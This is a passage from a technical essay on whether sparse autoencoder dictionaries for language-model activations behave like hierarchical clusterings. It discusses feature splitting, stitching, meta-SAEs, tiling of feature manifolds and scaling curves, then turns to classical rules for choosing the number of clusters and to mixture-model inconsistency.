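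Activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so there are many more directions to choose from, and widening a dictionary of them could resemble growing a tree. Each latent in the wider dictionary would then be a more specific version of exactly one latent in the narrower dictionary, and the narrower dictionary would cover everything the wider one covers, in less detail.

Bricken and colleagues found some changes of this kind. Their general latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. A more specific latent for "the" in writing about machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". But other latents merged, so the links between widths didn't form a tree.

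They linked two latents from dictionaries of different widths if the similarity of their activity exceeded about 0.4. They chose this threshold to keep the graph small enough to read while still showing the variety of splitting. A stricter threshold would remove some links and might remove some of the apparent merging. A better test would also check whether linked latents contain the same information.

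### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues devised such a test, which they call stitching. They applied it to eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304. They repeated it on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

An SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents, so one can copy a latent from a wide SAE into a narrow one trained on the same activations. The reconstruction error should fall if the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, and should rise if the narrow SAE already has that information, because the sum will then include it twice.

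Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so the latents were first sorted into two groups by direction. A latent of the wider SAE counted as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent of the narrower one was below 0.7, and otherwise as a reconstruction latent. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of this work, describe the threshold of 0.7 as somewhat arbitrary. They also give the results of adding each latent of the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one by itself:

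| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Direction therefore predicted a latent's effect on the error well for the novel latents, about 96% of which lowered it, but less well for the reconstruction latents, about a third of which also lowered it. Evidently, a latent can point in nearly the same direction as an existing one and still improve the reconstruction.

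One of the novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure". The most similar latent in the narrower SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, concerned words like "suggest" and "report". The narrower SAE's error was 0.59 higher on inputs where the "make sure" latent was active than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher. So these inputs are harder for both SAEs, but especially for the narrower one, as we would expect if it lacked something specific.

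Leask and colleagues couldn't simply add the reconstruction latents, so they swapped them. They linked each latent of the wider SAE to all the latents of the narrower one that passed the threshold, and swapped whole linked groups. Swaps generally raised the error but almost always reduced the number of active latents. The researchers could move gradually from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others.

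Widening a dictionary has at least three effects. It can split a latent into more specific ones, merge several latents into a composite, and cover content that the narrower dictionary missed. Of these, only splitting resembles moving down a dendrogram.

The evidence for merging is that some latents in the wider SAE were similar enough to several latents in the narrower one to pass the threshold. This evidence is weaker the more similar those several latents are to one another, because a single new latent can easily resemble latents that point in nearly the same direction without combining them.

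If the directions are at right angles to each other, a latent can reach the 0.7 threshold with two of them only if it lies almost exactly halfway between them. This is because the squares of its cosines with all the directions can add up to at most 1, and 0.7 squared is 0.49. An equal blend of three would have a cosine of about 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel. The method may therefore report false merges as well as miss real ones.

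Differences between training runs probably don't explain the new latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents had a counterpart above the threshold. Between widths 768 and 1,536, only 57% did.

Bussmann and Leask also combined latents from SAEs of several widths into single dictionaries. They added only latents unlike those already present, then retrained the directions. One such dictionary, with 40,214 latents, had a lower error than their ordinary SAE with 98,304. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the combined dictionaries had many more latents active at a time.

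A dendrogram allows something similar, since the user can cut different branches at different distances. The tree for the eight numbers yields 26 partitions this way, and only four of them come from a single horizontal cut. One of the others keeps {0, 1} and {4, 5} apart but leaves the four larger numbers together. So someone could accept the whole tree without accepting that one level is right everywhere.

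### Decomposing the latents of a wide dictionary

Stitching suggests that some latents of wide SAEs are composites. To investigate this, Leask and colleagues took the SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions, treating each direction as a data point. The meta-SAE approximated each direction using an average of about four meta-latents from a dictionary of 2,304. It explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions.

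The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The researchers also checked whether such descriptions fit in general. They gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. The model was right for 73% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, while random guessing would be right for about 20%.

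The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a narrower SAE, of width 3,072, trained directly on the network's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each of the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest direction from an SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of wide SAEs are often combinations of latents from narrower ones, and so aren't atomic.

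This is suggestive, but a meta-SAE would return shared parts even if the original latents were atomic. Suppose the network had an atomic feature for each physicist, and these features had similar directions, as the 2023 conjecture proposes. Their average would make a good meta-latent, and people would probably label it "physicist". That wouldn't show that Einstein's direction is a sum of "physicist" and other parts, just as finding a cluster's centre doesn't show that its points are made from it.

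The resemblance to narrower SAEs is open to the same objection, because a narrow SAE may also learn averages. Bussmann and Leask found a latent for weekdays in their 768-wide SAE and latents for individual days in the 49,152-wide one. The general latent was close to the mean of the specific ones, as a cluster centre would be. On this evidence, Monday could be an atomic feature or a combination of "weekday" with something else. The meta-SAE left nearly half of the variance unexplained, and that half may include much of what is specific to each latent.

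The Einstein example counts against the tree, whether or not the latent is atomic. In a dendrogram, any two clusters are either disjoint or one contains the other. But scientists and Germans overlap without either group containing the other, and words that start with E overlap with both. If the directions reflect all of these similarities, no single tree can represent them.

### What the coloured shapes add

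The coloured shapes show exactly how a wider dictionary differs from a tree. Suppose the network represents each object as the sum of one of three colour directions and one of three shape directions, with all six directions of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The dictionary of six latents reconstructs a blue square with "blue" and "square", each at a weight of 1. The dictionary of nine uses "blue square" alone at a weight of √2, which is less than the combined weight of 2 and so has a lower sparsity penalty.

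The latent for "blue square" has a cosine similarity of about 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". Each of the nine composites therefore has two parents, but a tree allows only one. The links also connect all fifteen latents into a single group, so stitching has to exchange all six parents for all nine composites at once.

The nine latents also don't draw any finer distinctions than the six, whereas a lower cut in a dendrogram always separates some points that were together before.

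Hierarchical clustering does badly on these objects. Two objects that differ only in colour or only in shape are √2 apart, and two that differ in both are 2 apart. Single linkage merges all nine at √2, because we can get from any object to any other by changing one property at a time. The tree goes straight from nine clusters to one, with no level for colours or shapes. K-means with k = 3 can group the objects by colour or by shape, and both partitions have a total error of 6. The six-latent dictionary can represent both groupings at once.

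So a dictionary can succeed here where clustering fails. But the SAE's penalty favours nine latents once the dictionary is wide enough to hold them, so anyone who wants to recover the six has to limit the width or use a different objective.

### Parents and children in the same dictionary

Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that if one latent is active only when another is, some change to the dictionary will lower the loss, unless the two directions are identical. So even if a network's features do form a hierarchy, the best dictionary for a wide SAE can't contain a latent for dogs alongside a separate latent for labradors.

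Suppose, for example, that the network represents an ordinary dog by a "dog" direction, and a labrador by the sum of "dog" and a "labrador" direction at right angles to it. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct everything, at a penalty of λ for an ordinary dog and 2λ for a labrador. If the "labrador" latent is replaced by one that points along the sum, and the "dog" latent is inactive on labradors, the width and the reconstruction stay the same but the penalty for a labrador falls to about 1.41λ. Unlike the earlier composite, which could push another feature out of the dictionary, this one displaces nothing the dictionary needs, because the "labrador" direction never occurs without the "dog" direction.

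The dictionary then has one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and a common example is a latent for words starting with S that is unexpectedly inactive on the word "short". In a wider dictionary, training may replace the latent for all other dogs with latents for other breeds, which is ordinary feature splitting. Dorrell treats both absorption and splitting as ways of turning a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories.

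In this respect the best dictionary resembles a horizontal cut, which never includes both a cluster and one of its subclusters. But it would have this form even if the network represented dogs in general and labradors separately. So, as Dorrell points out, feature splitting is not evidence that networks lack general features.

The proof concerns dictionaries that minimise the loss exactly, and real SAEs may not. Dorrell checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations of the optimality condition among about 14 million pairs of latents. Some pairs did violate it on French or German text and on code, which were unlike the SAE's training data. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on French Wikipedia whenever a certain grammatical latent was. So two latents can be parent and child in one collection of texts but not in another.

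In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a larger gap between theory and training. He made synthetic data with nested features. When there are two such features, the loss is known to favour merging them. None of the 200 trained SAEs recovered the full dictionary or merged the features, and neither did any of 3,300 further runs over a wider range of settings. Dorrell's theorem identifies which dictionaries the loss favours, but these results suggest that training may not find them.

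Dorrell also asks where splitting would end if width were unlimited. It can end before each training vector has its own latent, because vectors on the same ray from the offset can share one, and vectors within a distance λ of the offset don't need one. He trained a dictionary with room for 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and it used only four, one for each arm. So extra latents can stop lowering the loss beyond some width, but that width depends on λ and on the training vectors, and it needn't equal the number of features in the network.

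### Content that a narrow dictionary omits

The novel latents found by stitching suggest another difference from a dendrogram, which covers every point at every level. If we added the number 100 to the eight numbers, it would form its own cluster until distance 75 and then join the rest, so every cut would include it. But if an SAE has no suitable latents for part of an activation vector, that part remains in the reconstruction error.

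In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some latents split as the SAEs got wider. The narrowest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two and the widest had eleven. But the two wider SAEs also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the narrowest one.

The researchers then looked for latents for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Elements mentioned often almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely usually did not. Each SAE had a threshold frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent. This threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. In the widest SAE, only about 12 million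 latents were ever active, so the threshold was roughly one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active latents.

Even the widest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list all of them. This is good evidence that the dictionary lacked latents for some information the model had. The reconstruction may still have contained that information, since several latents can identify a concept together. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would be enough to identify New York City.

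Later work has made the distinction between splitting and new coverage more precise. Leask and colleagues measured the two separately in their stitching experiments, and Dorrell showed that the best dictionary can leave a feature in its error if that feature varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is inactive. A feature for earthquakes might meet this condition, since people write about earthquakes in many contexts. A dictionary with a latent for dogs can't leave out labradors this way, because the "labrador" direction is present only when the "dog" latent is active. The best dictionary will mix some of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" latent, even if the "labrador" and "dog" directions are at right angles.

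A narrow dictionary may therefore blend one missing feature into a more general latent and omit another. A wider dictionary can split the first from that latent and add the second if it has room. Only the blended feature behaves like a subcluster in a dendrogram.

The frequency result also affects how to interpret a missing feature. An SAE trained mostly on writing about London would probably find the boroughs at a much smaller width, even with the same network. We can't tell from Anthropic's comparison how much of the pattern reflects the SAE's training text and how much reflects what the network learned, because the SAE and the network were trained on similar mixtures of text.

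## Error curves and the search for a stopping point

A dendrogram lets an analyst postpone the choice of k, but most uses of clustering eventually need a number. The usual way to choose one is to plot the k-means error against k and look for an elbow, a point after which the curve falls much more slowly. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) call this rule "statistical folklore". The idea is that clusters added before the elbow separate real groups, while those added after it only split real groups.

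Let $W_k$ be the lowest k-means error with k clusters. For the eight numbers 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25, which divide naturally into two groups and also into four, $W_1$ to $W_4$ are 834, 34, 18 and 2. On an ordinary plot the elbow is at two clusters, because the second cluster reduces the error by 800 and the third and fourth reduce it by only 16 each. Measured as ratios, the second cluster divides the error by about 25, the third by 1.9, the fourth by 9 and the fifth by 1.3, so a plot on a logarithmic scale has elbows at both two and four clusters.

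Even when an elbow is defined precisely, its location can depend on whether we use the error or its logarithm. One index discussed in Schubert's *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) divides the drop in error just before k by the drop just after it, then subtracts 1. It gives 49 for two clusters and 31 for four. Applied to the logarithm of the error, it gives 4.0 for two clusters and 6.6 for four, so four now scores higher, and we can't determine from the data whether to take logarithms.

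### Three indices and eight numbers

Other rules give each k a score of its own. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed scoring each point i by

$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

where a(i) is the mean distance from i to the other members of its cluster and b(i) is the mean distance from i to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when a point is much nearer to its own cluster than to any other. With two clusters, the number 0 has a = 3.33 and b = 22.5, so it scores 0.85. The analyst picks the k with the highest mean score.

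The Calinski-Harabasz index, from 1974, compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. For n points it is

$$\mathrm{CH}(k)=\frac{(W_1-W_k)/(k-1)}{W_k/(n-k)},$$

and again the highest value wins.

| k | Error $W_k$ | Mean silhouette | Calinski-Harabasz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 34 | 0.85 | 141 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.79 | 113 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 555 |

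The silhouette is highest at two clusters, and Calinski-Harabasz is highest at four. Going from two clusters to four divides the error inside the clusters by 17, while the terms k − 1 and n − k, which penalize extra clusters, lower the Calinski-Harabasz index by a factor of only 4.5. The silhouette depends more on how far points are from the nearest other cluster. For a typical point, that distance falls from about 20 with two clusters to about 4 with four, and the tighter clusters don't make up for the drop. This is a reason to use the silhouette when separation between clusters matters most, and Calinski-Harabasz when tightness does.

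Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, started from the fact that the error falls even when the data have no clusters. Their gap statistic compares the observed error with the error $W'_k$ on simulated data without clusters, such as points drawn uniformly over the same range:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(k)=\text{mean of }\log W'_k-\log W_k .$$

The rule picks the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k+1) − $s_{k+1}$. The margin s allows for chance variation in the simulations. The documentation Debian distributes for an R version of the method defines s as the standard deviation of the simulated values times $\sqrt{1+1/B}$, where B is the number of simulated data sets. Unlike the other two indices, the gap statistic can return a single cluster.

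To keep the arithmetic short, we can replace the random data with eight evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 25, so that we need no margin. Their errors for one to four clusters are 536, 128, 57 and 26, and the gaps for our own eight numbers are −0.44, 1.32, 1.16 and 2.55. The gap first stops rising at two clusters, so the rule gives two. But the gap at four is much larger, so an analyst who took the k with the largest gap would pick four.

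### Rules tested on known answers

Perhaps some of these rules are better than others. Milligan and Cooper (1985), in *An Examination of Procedures for Determining the Number of Clusters*, tested 30 of them on artificial data with two to five non-overlapping clusters. They grouped the data with four hierarchical methods, which recovered the true clusters very well at the correct level of the tree, so a wrong number came from the rule rather than from a poor grouping. Several rules worked fairly well and others did badly. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, the Calinski-Harabasz index and an index by Duda and Hart were among the best.

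This is good evidence against the rules that did badly, since they failed on easy data. It is weaker evidence that the rules that did well find a true k in general. Milligan and Cooper had built one number of clusters into each data set, so the experiment couldn't test what a rule should do with data that have two good levels, like the eight numbers. They warned that some rules' performance might depend on the data.

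### Data without an elbow

Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. K-means cuts the interval into k equal pieces, and the variance of points spread evenly over a piece of length 1/k is

$$\frac{1}{12k^2}.$$

This is also the mean squared error of the whole clustering, so each doubling of k divides the error by four. In d dimensions, we can cut a cube of side 1 into k small cubes of side $k^{-1/d}$, which gives a mean squared error of

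$$\frac{d}{12}\,k^{-2/d}.$$

Other shapes give slightly lower error than cubes, but the error still falls at the same rate as k grows. Doubling k divides the error by 4 in one dimension, by 2 in two dimensions and by only about 1.15 in ten dimensions.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, these curves are straight lines, so they have no elbow. On ordinary axes they seem to have one, but its position depends on the range of k plotted. The library pyclustering, for example, draws a line between the two ends of the curve and picks the k whose point on the curve lies farthest from that line. For data spread evenly over an interval, this gives 3 if the plot runs from k = 1 to 10, 6 if it runs to 100, and 13 if it runs to 1,000.

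Schubert ran elbow rules and several alternatives on toy data sets, including one with no clusters and one with 25 blobs, some touching. All the elbow rules found the right number for three well-separated clusters. On the 25 blobs, their answers ranged from 3 to 38, while Calinski-Harabasz gave 25 and the silhouette gave 21. He concludes that teachers should drop the elbow rule or explain the better alternatives. He also notes that Robert Thorndike, usually credited with the rule, had doubts about it in 1953.

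The better rules can also find clusters in evenly spread data. Calinski-Harabasz selected 9 clusters when Schubert allowed up to 10, and 20 when he allowed up to 25, although a user could have seen that the scores were poor. The gap statistic also found clusters, even though its reference data are uniform.

Schubert generated 25 blobs, but he thinks that 8 and 25 clusters may both be useful. The largest improvement comes at 8, when the clusters capture the broad layout. At 21, the clusters match the blobs except where blobs touch.

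Schubert proposes a baseline in which data without clusters have an error of $W_1/k$. This rate is right in two dimensions, but he derives it for an interval, where the rate is $1/k^2$. He gets the wrong rate because he adds the variances of the pieces instead of averaging them. In ten dimensions the baseline would fall too fast, and an analyst who relied on it could miss real clusters. Any test of this kind requires knowing how fast the error would fall without clusters, and nobody knows that for activation vectors.

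### The error curve of a sparse dictionary

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI measured how the error of an SAE depends on its size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on activations from GPT-4, the widest with 16 million latents. Write m for the width and ℓ for the number of latents active at a time. With rounded coefficients, the formula they fitted is

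$$L(m,\ell)=0.61\,\ell^{\,0.26}\,m^{-(0.017+0.042\ln \ell)}+0.27\,\ell^{-0.085}.$$

Here L is the squared error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation vector. The first term falls as the dictionary widens, and the second is a floor that depends only on the sparsity level.

With 32 active latents, each doubling of the width lowers the first term by about 11%, and the floor is about 0.20. The formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. With 128 active latents, each doubling lowers the first term by about 14%. The curve flattens gradually toward its floor, and no width stands out.

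Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, and suggest that it may come from noise or from some other kind of structure in the activations. An SAE that reaches the floor hasn't necessarily found everything there is to find. A dictionary of unlimited width could reconstruct every vector perfectly, so the floor describes the SAEs they trained and isn't a limit on all dictionaries. The fitted formula must therefore fail at some greater width.

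They also say that comparing errors at different widths isn't really fair, because a wider SAE has more latents to choose from and so can pass on more information with the same number active. So they also used other measures, such as how well a language model works when the SAE's output replaces the model's activations. These generally improved with width too, so they didn't provide a stopping point either.

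At 32 active latents, the exponent on m is about −0.16. K-means on evenly spread data in 12 dimensions has almost the same exponent, −2/12. The match is only formal, since an SAE with 32 active latents isn't doing k-means, but it shows that data with no distinct units can produce a curve of this shape.

### Latents spread along a curve

Some features may be continuous. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention days, years and colours as features that language models represent in a circle. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space whose points are the different values of a single feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what an SAE does with such a feature.

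Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, with an average penalty of 1.27λ. If we use eight latents in evenly spaced directions and rebuild each point from the two nearest, the penalty falls to about 1.05λ, and with 24 it falls to about 1.006λ. The penalty can never fall below λ, and each doubling of the number of latents cuts the excess over λ by roughly a factor of four, just as doubling k cuts the k-means error on an interval.

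When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on a circle, the SAEs spread their latents around it, each active on its own arc, a pattern the researchers call tiling. Four latents were enough to describe the circle's plane, but the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens.

A latent used for tiling is not available for a rarer feature. In their model of this competition, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving a feature n latents leaves a loss proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A large α means that frequencies fall off quickly, and a small β means that tiling goes on paying for a long time. When α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. When β is less than α, it grows only as

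$$m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05. With that β and an α of 0.5, doubling the width would raise the number of features found by about 62%.

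Their own experiments also give the best reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When the points varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped improving at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature, one for each direction along each axis.

A likely explanation is the way a ReLU encoder decides which latents are active. A latent switches on when the activation vector reaches far enough in the latent's direction, so it can't cover the same narrow range of angles for vectors of every length. Suppose its threshold makes it active within 22.5 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1. On a circle of radius 2 it is active within about 62 degrees, and on a circle of radius 0.5 it is never active.

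Tiling a circle should also produce latents in real SAEs that point in nearly the same direction. Neighbours among 24 latents on a circle, for example, have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked at Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, and found few latents with a neighbour that close. In one of these SAEs, with 262,000 latents, the close neighbours they examined had stopped activating. SAEs they trained on an image model had many more close pairs, but some of these may have been plain duplicates. They leave open whether tiling is a serious problem in practice. The Gemma result counts against heavy tiling of circles in that model, but it is weaker evidence about tiling of high-dimensional spheres, where latents can lie farther apart.

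It is also unclear what to count. A circle could count as one feature because it represents one thing, or as two because it lies in a plane. An SAE might use four latents for it, or 24. Like the five components and four modes of Hennig's mixture, these numbers don't conflict, but a researcher who asks for the true width has to say which of them she means.

### How fast the count grows

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a lower bound on the number of directions that a feature of several dimensions can require. Take a feature whose values cover a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and look for a dictionary that can bring every point to within a distance ε using at most ℓ directions at a time. If ℓ is less than d, the number of directions is at least

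$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-\ell)/\ell},$$

where C doesn't depend on ε.

We can check this by hand in a plane with one active direction. If ε is a tenth of t, a line through the centre covers the points within 5.7 degrees of it, so covering the whole circle takes 16 lines. With six dimensions and one active direction, the power in the formula is 100,000. The count is exponential in the dimension, but it falls quickly as more directions can be active together. The power is 100 with two active directions and 10 with three. With six, six directions at right angles reconstruct every point exactly.

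Dalili and Mahdavi argue that the sparsity penalty keeps an SAE from avoiding this, even if it has dozens of active latents and can spare six of them for the feature. As with "blue square", one latent pointing straight at a point incurs a smaller penalty than two axes that add up to it. They prove that turning a spare latent toward the space between the axes eventually lowers the loss, so the d axes alone are not the best solution. They also argue that training drives the dictionary toward about $(t/\lambda)^{d-1}$ latents for each such feature.

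The proof is convincing about what the loss favours, but less convincing about what training will produce. It assumes that every point lies at the same distance from the centre, that each gets the best possible weights, and that there are more latents than needed. When Michaud and colleagues varied the distance and used trained encoders, their SAEs settled near the axes.

Dalili and Mahdavi's remedy is an SAE whose units are whole subspaces. They prove that, for a single feature of this kind, the best solution of their new objective puts all of it in one unit. A circle would then count as one feature, but the user still has to choose the number of units and the maximum dimension of each.

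### A stopping rule for ideal dictionaries

Dorrell gives a condition for when more width stops helping. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error of length r on some activation vector, and we add a latent that points along this error, with a small weight w. The squared error falls from r² to (r − w)². Dorrell writes the penalty as 2λ times the weight, so the loss changes by

$$-2(r-\lambda)\,w+w^2 .$$

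A small enough weight therefore lowers the loss whenever r is greater than λ. Conversely, if a dictionary is locally optimal and leaves no error longer than λ, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

On some data, the width at which the loss stops falling is the stopping point that the error curve lacked. In Dorrell's cross, where one latent for each arm was enough, that width reflects the shape of the data.

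On a full circle, the condition is never met. Midway between two neighbouring latents, the best reconstruction leaves an error of λ divided by the cosine of half the angle between them, which is always slightly more than λ. Each further latent therefore lowers the loss a little, and the gains become very small but do not run out, contrary to what Dalili and Mahdavi expect. With a finite sample, the process ends at the latest when each ray of data has its own latent. A larger sample from the circle has more rays, so the stopping width grows with the amount of data.

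Like Dorrell's other results, this one concerns ideal dictionaries, which a trained SAE may not match.

### A long list of rare features

So far, a smooth curve may look like evidence that networks have no definite set of features. Yet Michaud and colleagues show that a definite list can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose each feature is a single direction at right angles to the others, and is either absent or present with strength 1. One latent reduces the loss on its feature from 1 to λ, so the best dictionary of width m has latents for the m most common features. If the i-th feature has frequency $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the loss that more latents could still remove is

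$$\sum_{i>m}p_i\,(1-\lambda)\;\propto\; m^{-\alpha},$$

which is a smooth power law. Nothing is split or tiled here, and every latent is a true feature. The picture also agrees with Anthropic's finding that common names were much more likely to have a latent.

Gao and colleagues saw no sharp corner in the loss curve, which rules out the simple picture in which a network's features are all equally common and equally strong. If a network had a thousand such features, each new latent would lower the loss by the same amount until the thousandth, and the curve would then go flat.

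But if frequencies have a long tail, the end of the list would barely affect the curve. Suppose there are exactly a million features and α is 0.5. An SAE with half a million latents would already remove all but about 0.03% of the loss that latents can remove. The other half million features would be real, and some might matter a great deal when they occur, but they would change the curve by less than we would expect it to vary between training runs.

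The tail might be estimated directly from how often latents are active. Michaud and colleagues measured this in two Gemma Scope SAEs and found that, between the 100th and the 10,000th most common latent, frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other. They take this to suggest an α between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative over that range of ranks, and a tail that fell so slowly could not continue forever. They also caution that splitting, composites and tiling could all make latent frequencies differ from feature frequencies.

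To tell a long tail from tiling, we have to look at what the new latents respond to. Latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in a narrower SAE would suggest a long tail, while latents that divide up a circle already covered by other latents would support tiling. A single SAE may well contain both, and the total error combines their effects.

Even a very low error doesn't show that an SAE has found the features. None of Plascencia's SAEs recovered the full dictionary, yet they reconstructed his synthetic data almost perfectly in all ten settings of the main experiment. Their latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. The best setting, with 512 latents, closely matched only 3.6% of those features on average. With the same penalty and data, SAEs with 256 latents, the true number of features, matched only 0.1%. These were plain ReLU SAEs, and other designs might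 do better.

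## Probability models and code length

The error curves had no clear stopping point partly because the error includes no penalty for an extra cluster or latent. Statisticians often use a probability model to set such a penalty. In a mixture model, the number of components, k, is a parameter like the means and the spreads, so we can assess how well the data support each value of k.

### The number of components as a parameter

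Suppose the model draws each point from one of k Gaussians on a line. It has k means, k standard deviations and k − 1 free weights, since the weights add up to 1, which makes 3k − 1 parameters. For each k, we find the parameter values that give the data the highest likelihood, $\hat L_k$. This can't fall as k rises, because a mixture can always give an extra component a weight of zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, therefore adds a penalty:

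$$\mathrm{BIC}(k)=-2\ln \hat L_k+p_k\ln n,$$

where $p_k$ is the number of parameters and n the number of points. The k with the lowest value wins. Another Gaussian on a line adds three parameters, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1.5 ln n. That is about 10.4 for 1,000 points and 20.7 for a million. (The user also has to keep the spreads above some minimum, because a Gaussian that shrinks onto a single point has unlimited likelihood.)

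BIC approximates a longer Bayesian calculation, in which the analyst gives each k a prior probability, averages the likelihood over the possible parameter values, and gets a posterior probability for each k. The averaging penalises unnecessary components because most parameter values in a larger model fit the data badly.

According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior on the number of components converges to the true number when the data come from an identifiable mixture of the chosen family. A mixture is identifiable if only one set of components and weights produces its density, ignoring their order. Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, but mixtures of uniform distributions are not. For example, an equal mixture of a uniform on [0, 1] and a uniform on [1, 2] is the same as a single uniform on [0, 2],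 so it is impossible to determine from data whether there are one or two components.

So if "cluster" means "Gaussian component", the true k for Hennig's mixture of five Gaussians is five, even though the density has only four peaks. With enough data, the posterior would converge to five.

### A slightly wrong family

Real groups are rarely exactly Gaussian. Suppose the data are independent draws from a distribution that is not a finite mixture of the chosen family, even if it differs only slightly from one. In *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) prove that, under mild conditions, the posterior probability of every fixed number of components then tends to zero as the data grow.

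The prior must give some probability to mixtures arbitrarily close to the true distribution. The family of component distributions must meet three other conditions. Similar parameters must give similar distributions, mixtures must be identifiable, and a component must become either arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily concentrated as its parameters become extreme. Gaussians with unknown means and covariances meet all three.

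The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, shows how the number of components grows with the amount of data. It is an average of Gaussians with the same centre and a continuous range of spreads, so finite mixtures can come as close to it as we like without ever matching it. For a Laplace distribution of scale 1, the best single Gaussian loses about 0.072 in log-likelihood per point relative to the true distribution. Two Gaussians can bring the loss below 0.01, so on average the second component's gain exceeds BIC's penalty once there are a little over 100 points. A third can gain less than 0.01 per point, so it needs more than 1,000 points. Later components gain less still, but the gain is proportional to n and the penalty only to ln n, so with enough data BIC will always favour adding more.

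The proof first uses a theorem of Lorraine Schwartz to show that the posterior concentrates on distributions close to the true one. Cai and colleagues then show that mixtures with at most k components can't get arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a sequence of such mixtures did. If their parameters stay within bounds, a subsequence converges to a mixture that has at most k components and equals the true distribution, which contradicts the assumption that no such mixture equals it. If the parameters don't stay within bounds, a component that keeps a noticeable weight flattens out or narrows to a spike, so the sequence can't approach the true distribution.

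The mixtures in the theorem still approach the true density, but k can't be read as the number of groups. This is easy to miss because, at any one sample size, the posterior may concentrate on a single value of k. Capping k doesn't help much, since the posterior then typically concentrates on the cap.

Cai and colleagues tested this on samples of 50 to 10,000 points. With data from one or two Gaussians, the posterior settled on the right number, but with Laplace data it kept moving to larger numbers as the sample grew. The same happened when only 1% of the points came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two Gaussians. The Laplace points in that test lay well away from both Gaussians, so a count of three would be defensible, but not one that keeps growing.

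They also fitted Gaussian mixtures to gene-expression data from 3,008 mouse brain cells. The posterior number of clusters matched the accepted number of cell types when they used 100 cells, then rose as they added more. This result is harder to interpret than the Laplace test, where they knew the number of groups, because a larger sample might contain real subtypes that the accepted labels leave out.

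### Too many clusters with the right family

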